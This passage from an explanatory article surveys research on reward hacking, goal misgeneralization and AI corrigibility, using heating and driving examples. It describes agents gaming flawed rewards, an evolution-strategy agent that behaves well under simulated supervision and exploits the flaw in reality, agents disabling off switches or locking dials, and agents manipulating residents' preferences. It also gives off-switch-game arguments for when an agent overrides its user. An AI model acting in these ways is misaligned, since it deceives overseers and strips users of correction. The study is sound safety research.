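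Larger agents reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At the prices in the paper, an emergency visit costs \$1,350 and a unit of insulin \$0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger agents' extra insulin still cost more than the visits it prevented, and the harm grew without any sudden switch in behaviour.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reversed the roles of cost and health, so that the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin and the true reward is the patient's health. An agent trained on the proxy alone did about eight times worse on the health measure than the policy they started from.

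A preference for cheap treatment is therefore the true reward in one paper and part of the faulty proxy in the other. A patient with good insurance would probably choose the treatment that Pan and colleagues score as worse. In these experiments, the "true" reward reflects the preferences that the researchers chose to count. An insurer and a patient could disagree about whether a stronger agent was better.

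### How much crash risk a driving reward permits

In automated driving, the penalty for a crash plays the same role as the comfort weight in a heating system. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and develops eight sanity checks for their reward functions. Four of the checks are for definite faults: unsafe rewards for a means instead of an outcome, rankings that contradict what people agree on, a wrong tolerance for risk, and loopholes that agents learn to exploit. The other four are for warning signs, such as missing or duplicated attributes, trial-and-error tuning and an incomplete description of the problem.

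In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the reward function scored a means to an end. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues checked whether reward functions score a drive that crashes halfway to its destination below leaving the car parked. They could calculate this for nine reward functions, and seven of them scored the crash higher. This can happen when the reward for covering half the distance outweighs the penalty for crashing.

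To check risk tolerance, they calculated how reliable a car would have to be before driving scored as well as staying parked. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip and $p$ is the chance of completing it, the two options are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose a completed 1 km trip is worth 100, staying parked is worth 0, and crashing halfway is worth −10. Driving then breaks even at one completed trip for every ten crashes, or one crash every 600 metres. The designer would have to value a crash at about −10 million to make parking the better choice for any car that crashes more than once per 100,000 km.

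None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest one, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such a driver before parking became the better choice. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

These results show what the rewards permit, not how often the trained agents crashed. A completed trip would normally still earn more reward than a crash, so a more skilled agent has reason to crash less. The low crash penalty matters most when speed and safety conflict, as on an icy night or when passing close to a cyclist would save time. In those cases, a stronger optimiser follows the reward's trade-off between speed and safety more exactly.

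One defence of low penalties is that an agent that still drives badly would learn not to move if the penalty were realistic. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its real value as the agent improves. This keeps the small penalty as a temporary aid to learning, separate from the objective.

Knox and colleagues also found a habit that could hide flaws from designers. Eight of the research teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for tuning. If so, they fit the reward to a weaker agent than the one that eventually uses it. Experiments by Pan and colleagues show why this is risky, because a small agent may merge politely under a reward that leads a larger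 one to block the ramp.

The survey is from 2021 and covers research papers, so it doesn't show what rewards manufacturers use today. In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues still used the self-driving car as their example of a system whose objective is too complicated to write down correctly.

### A wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent can also learn a proxy goal even when its reward is correctly specified. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so running right earned the same reward as fetching the coin.

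The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Reach the end" predicted its behaviour better than "get the coin". Koch and colleagues call such a description a *behavioural objective*. They don't claim that the agent represents this goal inside its network.

In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

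A heating agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose designers correctly reward it for keeping residents comfortable, but train it only in houses where everyone comes home at six. It might learn to warm the house at six. If it is then installed in the home of someone who works nights, it will still reach its target temperature reliably, but it will heat the house while it is empty and leave it cold when the resident wakes up.

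Koch and colleagues, like Marklund and colleagues, argue that a wrong goal is more dangerous in a more competent agent. But they also suggest that a larger model may sometimes be less likely to learn a wrong goal, because it can learn a reward that is hard to predict instead of an easier substitute.

More varied training helped. Agents trained with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of cases ran past it less often as that share rose. But this remedy requires a correct reward. If designers reward the agent for average speed, training it on more kinds of traffic only gives it more opportunities to discover the strategy of blocking the ramp.

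### Staying close to a known policy

When the reward may be wrong, designers can limit how far the agent departs from a reference policy that already works acceptably. Laidlaw and colleagues worked out when this limit protects the true reward.

They begin with how people choose proxies. Someone who picks average speed is thinking of ordinary traffic, where higher speeds go with shorter journeys. This is why their definition of reward hacking, given earlier, covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. They write $r$ for this correlation, measured across the states and actions that occur under that policy.

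This definition helps explain why Pan and colleagues saw agents hack the proxy even though, in most of their settings, it had a strong positive correlation with the true reward. A correlation measured in ordinary traffic doesn't show how the two rewards relate when a car stands on a ramp for an hour, because people hardly ever drive like that. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the traffic, COVID and insulin simulators, a language model and a small tomato-watering game. In every case the two rewards were correlated under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy lowered the true reward.

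They then proved a lower bound on how much the true reward $R$ changes when a policy $\pi$, optimised for the proxy $\tilde R$, replaces the reference policy $\pi_0$:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

As before, $J$ is a policy's expected reward. Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy, so both changes in the formula are in standard deviations. The term $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy differs from the reference policy in how often it takes each action in each state. Suppose that $r$ is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the true reward rises by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the bound allows the true reward to fall by as much as 0.43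 standard deviations.

The agent therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty that grows with $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty.

Chi-squared rises sharply when a new controller makes rare situations common. If a house was below 15 °C for 1% of the time under the old controller and is that cold half the time under the new one, $\chi^2$ is about 24, considering only whether the house is below 15 °C. If the house was that cold only 0.01% of the time before, $\chi^2$ is about 2,500. KL divergence, the more usual measure, rises only from 1.6 to 3.9, so a penalty based on it does less to deter an agent from moving into situations where nobody has checked the proxy.

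#### Why compare states and not just actions

The usual practice with language models is to penalise differences in the actions that two policies would choose in the same state. In a physical system, that penalty can stay small even when the outcomes are very different. Laidlaw and colleagues show an insulin policy that tends to give slightly less than the reference policy at each step. The shortfalls add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the states visited measures the change in glucose directly.

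They also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a minimum change in true reward. This may be one reason the detectors Pan and colleagues tried were unreliable, since they also compared actions. The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because its action doesn't affect any later state.

Measuring differences in states is harder, because nobody can list every state of a road network. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network, the *discriminator*, to tell whether a state and action came from the new policy or the reference policy. When the discriminator strongly attributes them to the new policy, the agent's reward goes down.

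The table gives the true reward for the chi-squared versions. Values closer to zero are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Insulin | COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, close in actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| Proxy, close in states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
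| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Optimising the proxy alone made traffic 25 times worse than the reference by this measure. With the penalty on states and actions, optimising the same proxy improved traffic by about 84% as much as training on the true reward did. For insulin, the figure was 86%. The penalty on actions alone worked nearly as well in traffic, but it gave no improvement for insulin or COVID.

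These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by comparing the true reward. Deployers who rely on a proxy usually can't measure the true reward, so they couldn't choose a penalty strength this way.

### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, asked how badly a policy could do if the true reward were the least favourable one that still fits the correlation. Let $\mathcal{R}_r$ be the set of all rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, scaled to the same mean and spread. Their agent solves

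$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_r} J(\pi, R)$$

The inner problem has an exact solution. After rescaling the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, the agent has to maximise

$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

where $m$ is the average proxy reward of the new policy. In the earlier example, with $r = 0.8$, $m = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 5$, this gives −0.4. The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues gave −0.43, so it was slightly too pessimistic.

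Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in the same simulators and also reran the older method with a more thoroughly trained discriminator. In the table, "worst" is the result under the least favourable reward, in standard deviations above or below the reference, and "true" is the original true reward. The scale for traffic differs from that in the previous table.

| Policy | Traffic, worst | Traffic, true | Insulin, worst | Insulin, true | COVID, worst | COVID, true |
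|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | −1,004 | 0 | −79.7 | 0 | −12.01 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' method | −19,600 | −666 | −27.5 | −49.7 | −5,310,000 | −12.84 |
| Same, better discriminator | −13,500 | −799 | −8.8 | −48.3 | −4,460,000 | −11.06 |
| Worst-case method | −268 | −750 | −1.7 | −48.2 | −63 | −11.01 |

In the rerun, staying close to the reference again improved traffic and insulin dosing. The improvement did not recur in the COVID simulator, where the older method did worse than the reference until the discriminator had more training.

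The worst-case method greatly reduces the possible loss, but every worst case is still below zero, so Liu and colleagues can't guarantee that these policies beat the reference under every reward in the set. In traffic, the extra caution also reduced the actual gain, lowering the true reward from −666 to −750.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known attributes, which rules out many implausible rewards. When the true reward used only attributes in the proxy, the method's worst case was above the reference by 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the COVID simulator. When Liu and colleagues allowed for attributes missing from the proxy, such as political cost, the worst cases fell below the reference, to −0.12 and −0.17, so this guarantee also fails when the designer leaves out a relevant attribute.

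The choice of $r$ also matters a great deal, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find the best value. They trained traffic agents with values from 0.1 to 0.9. Of the eight values up to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 led to a better true reward than the reference policy, and the other six made journeys worse. They chose 0.3 without using the true reward, because it had the best worst-case result, and in traffic that choice worked. They suggest starting with a moderate value if nothing is known about the correlation.

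Training the discriminator better mattered because an agent can exploit the penalty itself. In the original method, the discriminator received few updates and gave poor estimates, so the traffic agent still entered some situations that the reference policy never produced. More training cut the time the agent spent in them by about half, and the worst-case method cut it to zero, as measured by the discriminator. In the COVID and insulin simulators, the discriminator detected no such situations for any policy, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare ones. A stronger agent would presumably be better at finding whatever the discriminator misses, but these experiments didn't vary the agent's strength.

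### The price of staying close

The COVID results show how much improvement can be lost by keeping a policy close to the reference. Training on the true reward improved on the reference by 9.6 points, while the policy kept close to the reference's states and actions gained only 1.1. The best of the restrained policies gained 2.0. Some of the shortfall may come from the proxy, which left out political cost, but the penalty may also have ruled out good policies that were too far from the reference.

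The penalty applies to useful novelty as well as harmful novelty. In the simulated Brussels house, an optimiser with a forecast could warm the rooms before the family came home, which the existing feedback controller failed to do. If the old controller were the reference, a warm, empty house just before the family's return would be a rare state, and the agent would be penalised for creating it. If that state had never occurred under the old controller, the lower bound wouldn't apply to any policy that produced it.

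Someone also has to judge whether the reference policy is acceptable, because a new policy counts as reward hacking only if it does worse than the reference. A landlord might take the current heating controller as the reference, although it has kept the flats at 18 °C for years. A new agent that saves energy and keeps them at 18.2 °C would then not count as reward hacking, even if every tenant wanted 21 °C. Loosening the penalty would let the agent get closer to 21 °C, but it would also let the agent make the flats colder if the proxy rewards a lower bill.

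## How an agent comes to override its user

Tenants who want 21 °C can turn up the dial without waiting for a better objective, as long as the dial still has an effect. An agent *overrides* its user when it undoes or blocks such a correction, or keeps the user from making it. It may do this because the deployer built in a lock, because its control loop counteracts anything that changes the temperature, because it has learned that corrections reduce its reward, or because it has changed what the user asks for.

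### The deployer locks the dial

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in Colorado above 90 °F (32 °C), about 22,000 customers of the utility Xcel Energy lost control of their thermostats for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that when Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's house, the thermostat displayed a message about an "energy emergency" and stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). Some customers reported 88 °F (31 °C) indoors.

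The customers had joined a voluntary programme called AC Rewards. In exchange for a \$100 enrolment credit and \$25 a year, they let Xcel adjust their thermostats to relieve the grid. Members can normally reverse these adjustments, but the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) reports that Xcel locks the thermostats during declared energy emergencies.

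Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, told Denver7 that customers had chosen the programme for its incentives and had agreed to give up some control. He called the result "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but very helpful. The lockout, the first in the programme's six years, came when an unexpected outage in Pueblo coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. Talarico said he had no idea Xcel could lock the thermostat. To him, an emergency meant a danger to life or limb.

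Xcel, the deployer, wrote the rule that locked these people out, and the thermostats carried it out. No AI made the decision, so a better learning algorithm would have changed nothing. The possible remedies are clearer terms, advance notice and exceptions for people whose health depends on cooling. Xcel had a reason to want the lock, because an override at peak demand cancels the energy saving that the utility paid for, and residents are most likely to override on the hottest afternoons, when the grid is under the most strain.

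On another hot day three years later, Xcel Energy (2025) asked its Colorado customers to set their thermostats to 78 °F or higher between 3 and 10 p.m. Customers could ignore this request, but it doesn't show whether Xcel would still lock enrolled thermostats in a declared emergency.

### The control loop cancels the correction

A controller can also work against its user without having any rule about users. Suppose a resident is cold and plugs in an electric heater that would warm the room by 3 °C on its own. The thermostat senses the extra warmth and slows the heat pump. With the proportional controller from the first section, where $K K_p = 8$, the room ends up only a third of a degree warmer. If the controller also corrects for accumulated error, the room returns to the temperature at which the resident felt cold.

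This raises the resident's electricity bill without making the house warmer. In a house that loses 150 watts per degree, the electric heater draws 450 watts. The heat pump then delivers 450 watts less heat, which saves only 150 watts of electricity because the pump produces three units of heat per unit of electricity. The resident therefore pays for an extra 300 watts.

The controller is working as designed. Engineers call an outside influence on the temperature a *disturbance*, and a controller's job is to cancel disturbances. If the sun were warming the room, slowing the heat pump would be the right response. The sensor measures only temperature, so the controller responds the same way when somebody turns on a heater because they are cold. Turning up the dial makes the heat pump speed up instead, because it raises the target temperature. Whether the controller acts on a correction or cancels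 it can therefore depend entirely on where the correction enters the loop.

A controller that predicts its user can cancel a correction in advance. A resident might press the "warmer" button three times at nine every evening, adding half a degree each time. A controller with a model of this habit and a target of 18.5 °C can send a setpoint of 17 °C, which the three presses then raise to 18.5 °C. This works only if the resident always adds the same amount. Someone who turns the dial to 20 °C regardless of where it started will still get 20 °C, after a colder evening than the controller predicted.

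The designer can prevent this by having the agent treat a change to the dial as information about the goal instead of as another predictable load, like the evening's cooking. The agent then needs a model in which users act for reasons, which not all learning agents have.

### When interruptions cost reward

A learning agent may learn from experience that corrections reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting and 1 for carrying, which is more important. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields an average of 0.5, less than sorting does, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

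In this example, the reward function was correct and the person had a good reason to intervene, but the interventions still changed the task the robot was learning. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data to fix this is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

They propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of as an event in its environment. If $\pi$ is the policy the agent has learned and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what it must do when interrupted, such as stop moving, then the policy it actually follows is

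$$\theta_t I\,\pi^{\text{INT}} + (1-\theta_t I)\,\pi$$

Here $I$ indicates whether someone has called for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent then complies. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again.

The probability $\theta_t$ has to start below 1 and approach it over time. Otherwise the agent might never try certain actions, and so couldn't learn their effects. The proof therefore requires a stop button that sometimes fails by design, most often early in training, which is awkward in a physical system.

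Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, estimating the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, both move the old estimate towards a new one:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

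In both, $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take its best action next, even if someone is about to stop it. Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, so any reward lost to an interruption affects its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as it keeps trying every action in every state, and that Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which then uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

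#### The same override under two algorithms

In this invented example, a heating agent's reward is the negative of its energy use. It can hold the house at 20 °C all evening or lower the setpoint at seven. If it lowers the setpoint, a resident usually turns the heating back up at nine, and the backup heater then uses a lot of electricity. The agent might also be able to lock the dial, for a small penalty of 0.1.

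| Plan for the evening | Reward if nobody intervenes | Reward with the usual override |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 20 °C | −4 | −4 |
| Lower at seven | −2 | −5 |
| Lower at seven and lock the dial | −2.1 | −2.1 |

An agent trained with Q-learning chooses by the middle column. It lowers the setpoint every evening, leaves the dial unlocked, and lets the resident correct it every time. An agent trained with an algorithm that accounts for overrides chooses by the last column. It locks the dial if it can, and otherwise holds the house at 20 °C, which is what the resident wanted.

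Learning to avoid overrides isn't always bad for users, because the easiest way to avoid a correction may be to give them what they want. But if the designers let the agent control users' means of correcting it, taking those away may be easier. An agent that doesn't learn from overrides is safer in control of a lock, but it repeats the same unwelcome choice every evening.

#### Which algorithms adapt

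Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to any situation in which the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose, whether because of a supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor. They found that an agent might try to escape such changes in two ways. It can bring about states with fewer restrictions, for example by disabling an off switch, or adapt its policy to avoid triggering the restriction, for example by appearing harmless to an inspector.

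They tested four algorithms: Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa and an *evolution strategy*. "Virtual" Sarsa updates its estimates using an action drawn from its own policy, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the action actually carried out. An evolution strategy tries many variants of a policy and keeps those that earn the most reward, regardless of how they earn it.

In one test, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. But before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. Langlois and Everitt also used two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it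 can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In simulation | In reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | Yes | No |
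| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | Yes | No |

Each algorithm in the simulation test learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored the supervisor, who kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by staying in the simulation. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well in simulation and exploiting the reward's flaw in the real world. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable, although they earned the least, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

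The last two columns show that an algorithm that ignores interruptions leaves the off switch alone but also ignores damage to its own control, so it drinks the whisky. The results for the off switch were less stable than they appear in the table. Individual virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to the fixed learning rate.

Earlier researchers had explained the difference by whether an algorithm is *on-policy*, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following, or *off-policy*, like Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy and ignores interruptions. The difference depends instead on whether the algorithm's estimates include the effect of the modified actions.

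Data logging can also affect whether an agent adapts to overrides. When a resident overrides 18.5 °C with 20 °C, the log should record 20 °C as the executed action. If it records the agent's own 18.5 °C, the extra electricity appears to result from choosing that setpoint. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning then adapts to the intervention. An engineer who chose Q-learning for its indifference to overrides could therefore lose that property by logging the wrong action.

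These proofs and tests cover small problems in which the agent can store a value for every state and action. Many building controllers instead learn with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods such as PPO can easily be made safely interruptible. They also excluded scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at two every morning. A heating agent should not be completely indifferent to those, because it should warm the house beforehand.

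### The agent changes what the user asks for

An agent can also reduce overrides by changing people's preferences. For example, an agent might earn reward for low energy use and lose reward for each degree between the room temperature and the resident's setting. The resident wants 21 °C. Every day the agent tells the resident that the neighbours manage with 19 °C, and after two months the resident turns the dial down to 19 °C. The agent now fully satisfies the resident's preference and uses less energy, but the house is two degrees colder than the resident originally wanted.

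The objective caused this by scoring the agent against whatever the resident wants at the time. If the agent can influence what the resident wants, it can raise its score by changing either the house or the resident, and people may be easier to change. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, the agent steers the world towards a state in which nobody restricts it, but here that state includes the resident's habits.

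Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019), in *Breaching the Future*, illustrate how similar pressure is to compulsion. For workshops with 32 potential users of autonomous homes, they wrote two stories about a man called Donald, whose smart home aims for sustainability. In one, the system sends his car to be recycled overnight and orders him a bicycle. In the other, it only gives advice. Donald laughs at the first message and ignores it, but the messages continue all day, and over time his lifestyle shifts towards what the system recommends. Many designers would prefer the second system because it keeps the user involved, but both systems achieve much of their aim.

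The stories are fiction, so they aren't evidence that real systems do this. Nilsson and colleagues used them to draw out expectations that people rarely state. Participants expected to understand why a system acts and to keep control, and they expected the system to follow social norms and coordinate with the people in the house.

Influencing a user is harder to judge than locking her thermostat, because some influence is welcome. A resident who learns how much the last degree of heating costs may be glad to turn it down. One test is whether she would have agreed beforehand to how the agent changed her mind. She would probably accept an itemised bill but not a false claim about the neighbours. This test fails for changes that nobody can evaluate in advance. It also favours her earlier preferences over her later ones, even though she will have the later ones while living in the house.

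Limiting how far ahead the agent plans also helps. If its reward covers only one evening, it gains nothing from making the resident easier to please later. But a house heats up slowly, so an agent with a very short planning horizon controls the heating poorly. An agent can also influence people without planning to, if training favours messages that lead to fewer complaints.

Usage logs won't reliably reveal the problem. If residents override the agent less often each month, it may have learned what they like, or they may have given up correcting it.

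### When an agent gains by asking

Ignoring overrides keeps an agent from resisting them, but it also stops the agent learning from them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have an incentive to leave the final decision to its user. It uses a small *assistance game*, in which the agent and the human both pursue the human's objective, but only the human knows what it is.

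The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which gives the human a utility of $U$, or switch itself off, which gives 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it (for $U$) or switch the robot off (for 0). The robot has beliefs about $U$ but doesn't know its value.

Suppose a heating agent is considering whether to lower the temperature. It believes that this is worth +4 to the resident with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, perhaps because there might be a sick child in the house. Acting without asking is worth

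$$0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times (-10) = 1.2$$

A resident who never makes mistakes would allow the change when it is good and veto it when it is bad, so asking is worth $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$. The gain of 2 comes entirely from avoiding the bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

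Real residents make mistakes. If the resident gives the wrong answer at rate $e$, whichever case it is, asking is worth

$$0.8 \times 4(1-e) + 0.2 \times (-10)e = 3.2 - 5.2e$$

Asking the resident beats acting alone only while $e$ is below about 0.38. Asking is worth 2.68 if the resident errs 10% of the time, but 0.6 if the resident answers at random, which is half as much as acting alone.

Now suppose the agent treats energy savings as the goal itself, so it is certain that lowering the temperature is worth +4. Acting is worth 4, and so is asking a resident who never errs, since that resident would always agree. Asking a resident who errs with probability $e$ is worth only $4(1-e)$. The agent expects to gain nothing from asking because it considers every veto a mistake. It therefore has a reason to bypass the resident even if it has no drive for self-preservation.

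An uncertain agent has reason to ask only if it also connects the resident's answer with what the resident wants. If it models vetoes as random, with approval coming at a fixed rate $p$, asking is worth only $1.2p$. Since $p$ is below 1, the agent does better by acting without asking. The controller that treats its user as a disturbance makes the same mistake.

For the case in which the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the gain from asking:

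$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi^H$ is the probability that the human allows the action, so the derivative measures how closely the human's decision follows the action's real value. $C$ is the event that the human reverses what the robot would have done. The second term is the loss such reversals would cause if they were random. The robot gains by asking when the first term is larger, which happens when the robot is uncertain enough and the human is discerning enough.

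The formula allows for people who err less when more is at stake. Such a person can be modeled as approving a change with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic person. With $\beta = 4$, the resident in the example vetoes a welcome change 27% of the time but approves the harmful one only 8% of the time. Asking is then worth about 2.2.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the bell curve and this model of human error as unrealistic. It represents an erratic human as a rational one with a random utility function, which makes it easy to calculate the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a message from the human, which the robot uses to estimate the human's utilities. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch.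 If the human isn't, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will.

Designers can't simply make the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that knows nothing about its users has no good actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. More uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. Each question also takes some of the resident's attention. In the example, asking a faultless resident is worthwhile if the burden of the interruption is less than 2, but a controller that makes a decision every five minutes can't ask about each one.

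### When deference breaks down

The off-switch game gives a good reason for deference, but the reason depends on the agent's beliefs about its user.

#### Fallible users

Sometimes an agent serves people better by disobeying them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the general case in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a human gives the robot an order in each round, and the robot can follow it or do something else. The robot uses the orders to infer how much weight the human gives to each feature of an outcome.

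If a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the weights the human gives to different features provably does better on average than one that always obeys. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot's advantage grew with experience while its obedience fell, until it followed only the orders that were optimal. Erratic humans eventually gained the most, but the robot took longer to learn from them because their orders were less informative.

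These results assume that the robot's model is correct. Milli and colleagues also tested robots with incorrect models. A robot whose model omits a feature that the human cares about is less obedient than it should be, and may do worse than if it simply obeyed. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features is more obedient.

A hypothetical heating agent shows why omissions are so harmful. It assumes that residents care only about warmth and savings and want more of both. A resident tells it to open the vents, which makes the house colder and raises the bill. No weighting of warmth and savings makes that order sensible, so the agent treats it as a mistake. The agent neglected ventilation because its model omits air quality, and for the same reason it now dismisses the order that could have revealed the omission.

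Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. A robot can infer the weights by *maximum likelihood*, which picks those that make the orders so far most probable. Such a robot should almost always follow a human's first order, because some set of weights will usually explain a single order. If it disobeys that order, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should switch to obeying. Unlike the theoretically optimal method, maximum likelihood also leads to the same actions if the robot misjudges how rational the human is.

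#### Wrong beliefs

An agent can be uncertain and still have badly wrong beliefs. Suppose the heating agent puts the chance of harm from lowering the temperature at 1% when it is actually 20%, and the resident errs 10% of the time. The agent estimates that acting is worth 3.86 and asking 3.55, so it acts. At the true chance of harm, acting gives the resident 1.2 on average, while asking would give 2.68. With this resident, the agent stops asking whenever it estimates the chance of harm to be below about 4.3%, even if that estimate is wrong.

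The agent can also misjudge how often the resident is wrong. If it correctly estimates a 20% chance of harm but thinks the resident is wrong 40% of the time, it values asking at 1.12 and acts without asking.

Milli and colleagues assumed that the robot knows the form of the human's reward function and is missing only some numbers in it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) instead draws the robot's reward function at random, so that it doesn't always match the human's. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a type of assistance game.) The paper allows for this mismatch because the first version of any advanced system may contain errors, and an off switch is most useful when the design is flawed.

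Errors in models of people are hard to avoid. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) notes that the usual methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assume that people act optimally or deviate from this in one of two simple ways. The real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complicated. The paper works out how far behaviour can depart from each assumption before the inferred preferences become unreliable.

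One reply is to make correction work regardless of what the agent believes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers an agent that can't find out which reward function it should optimise. No single policy does well under every possible reward, but if a supervisor can watch the agent for a while and then replace its policy, this often limits how much the agent can lose in the worst case. A resident who can always restore 20 °C risks a few cold hours instead of a cold winter. This result depends on the supervisor being able to install any policy and on the agent not avoiding correction. A dial wired directly to the boiler meets the second condition better than one whose signal passes through the agent's software.

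#### Private information

A user can also reason perfectly and still give the wrong answer because the agent knows something she doesn't. Suppose a heat pump reports a fault, and the agent lowers the temperature to keep it from failing overnight. The resident knows only that the room is getting cold, so she would sensibly veto the change if asked. If the change is worth +4, the agent gets 4 by acting without asking and 0 by asking, because she would refuse. An agent that shares her goal, understands her well and has no false beliefs would therefore still override her.

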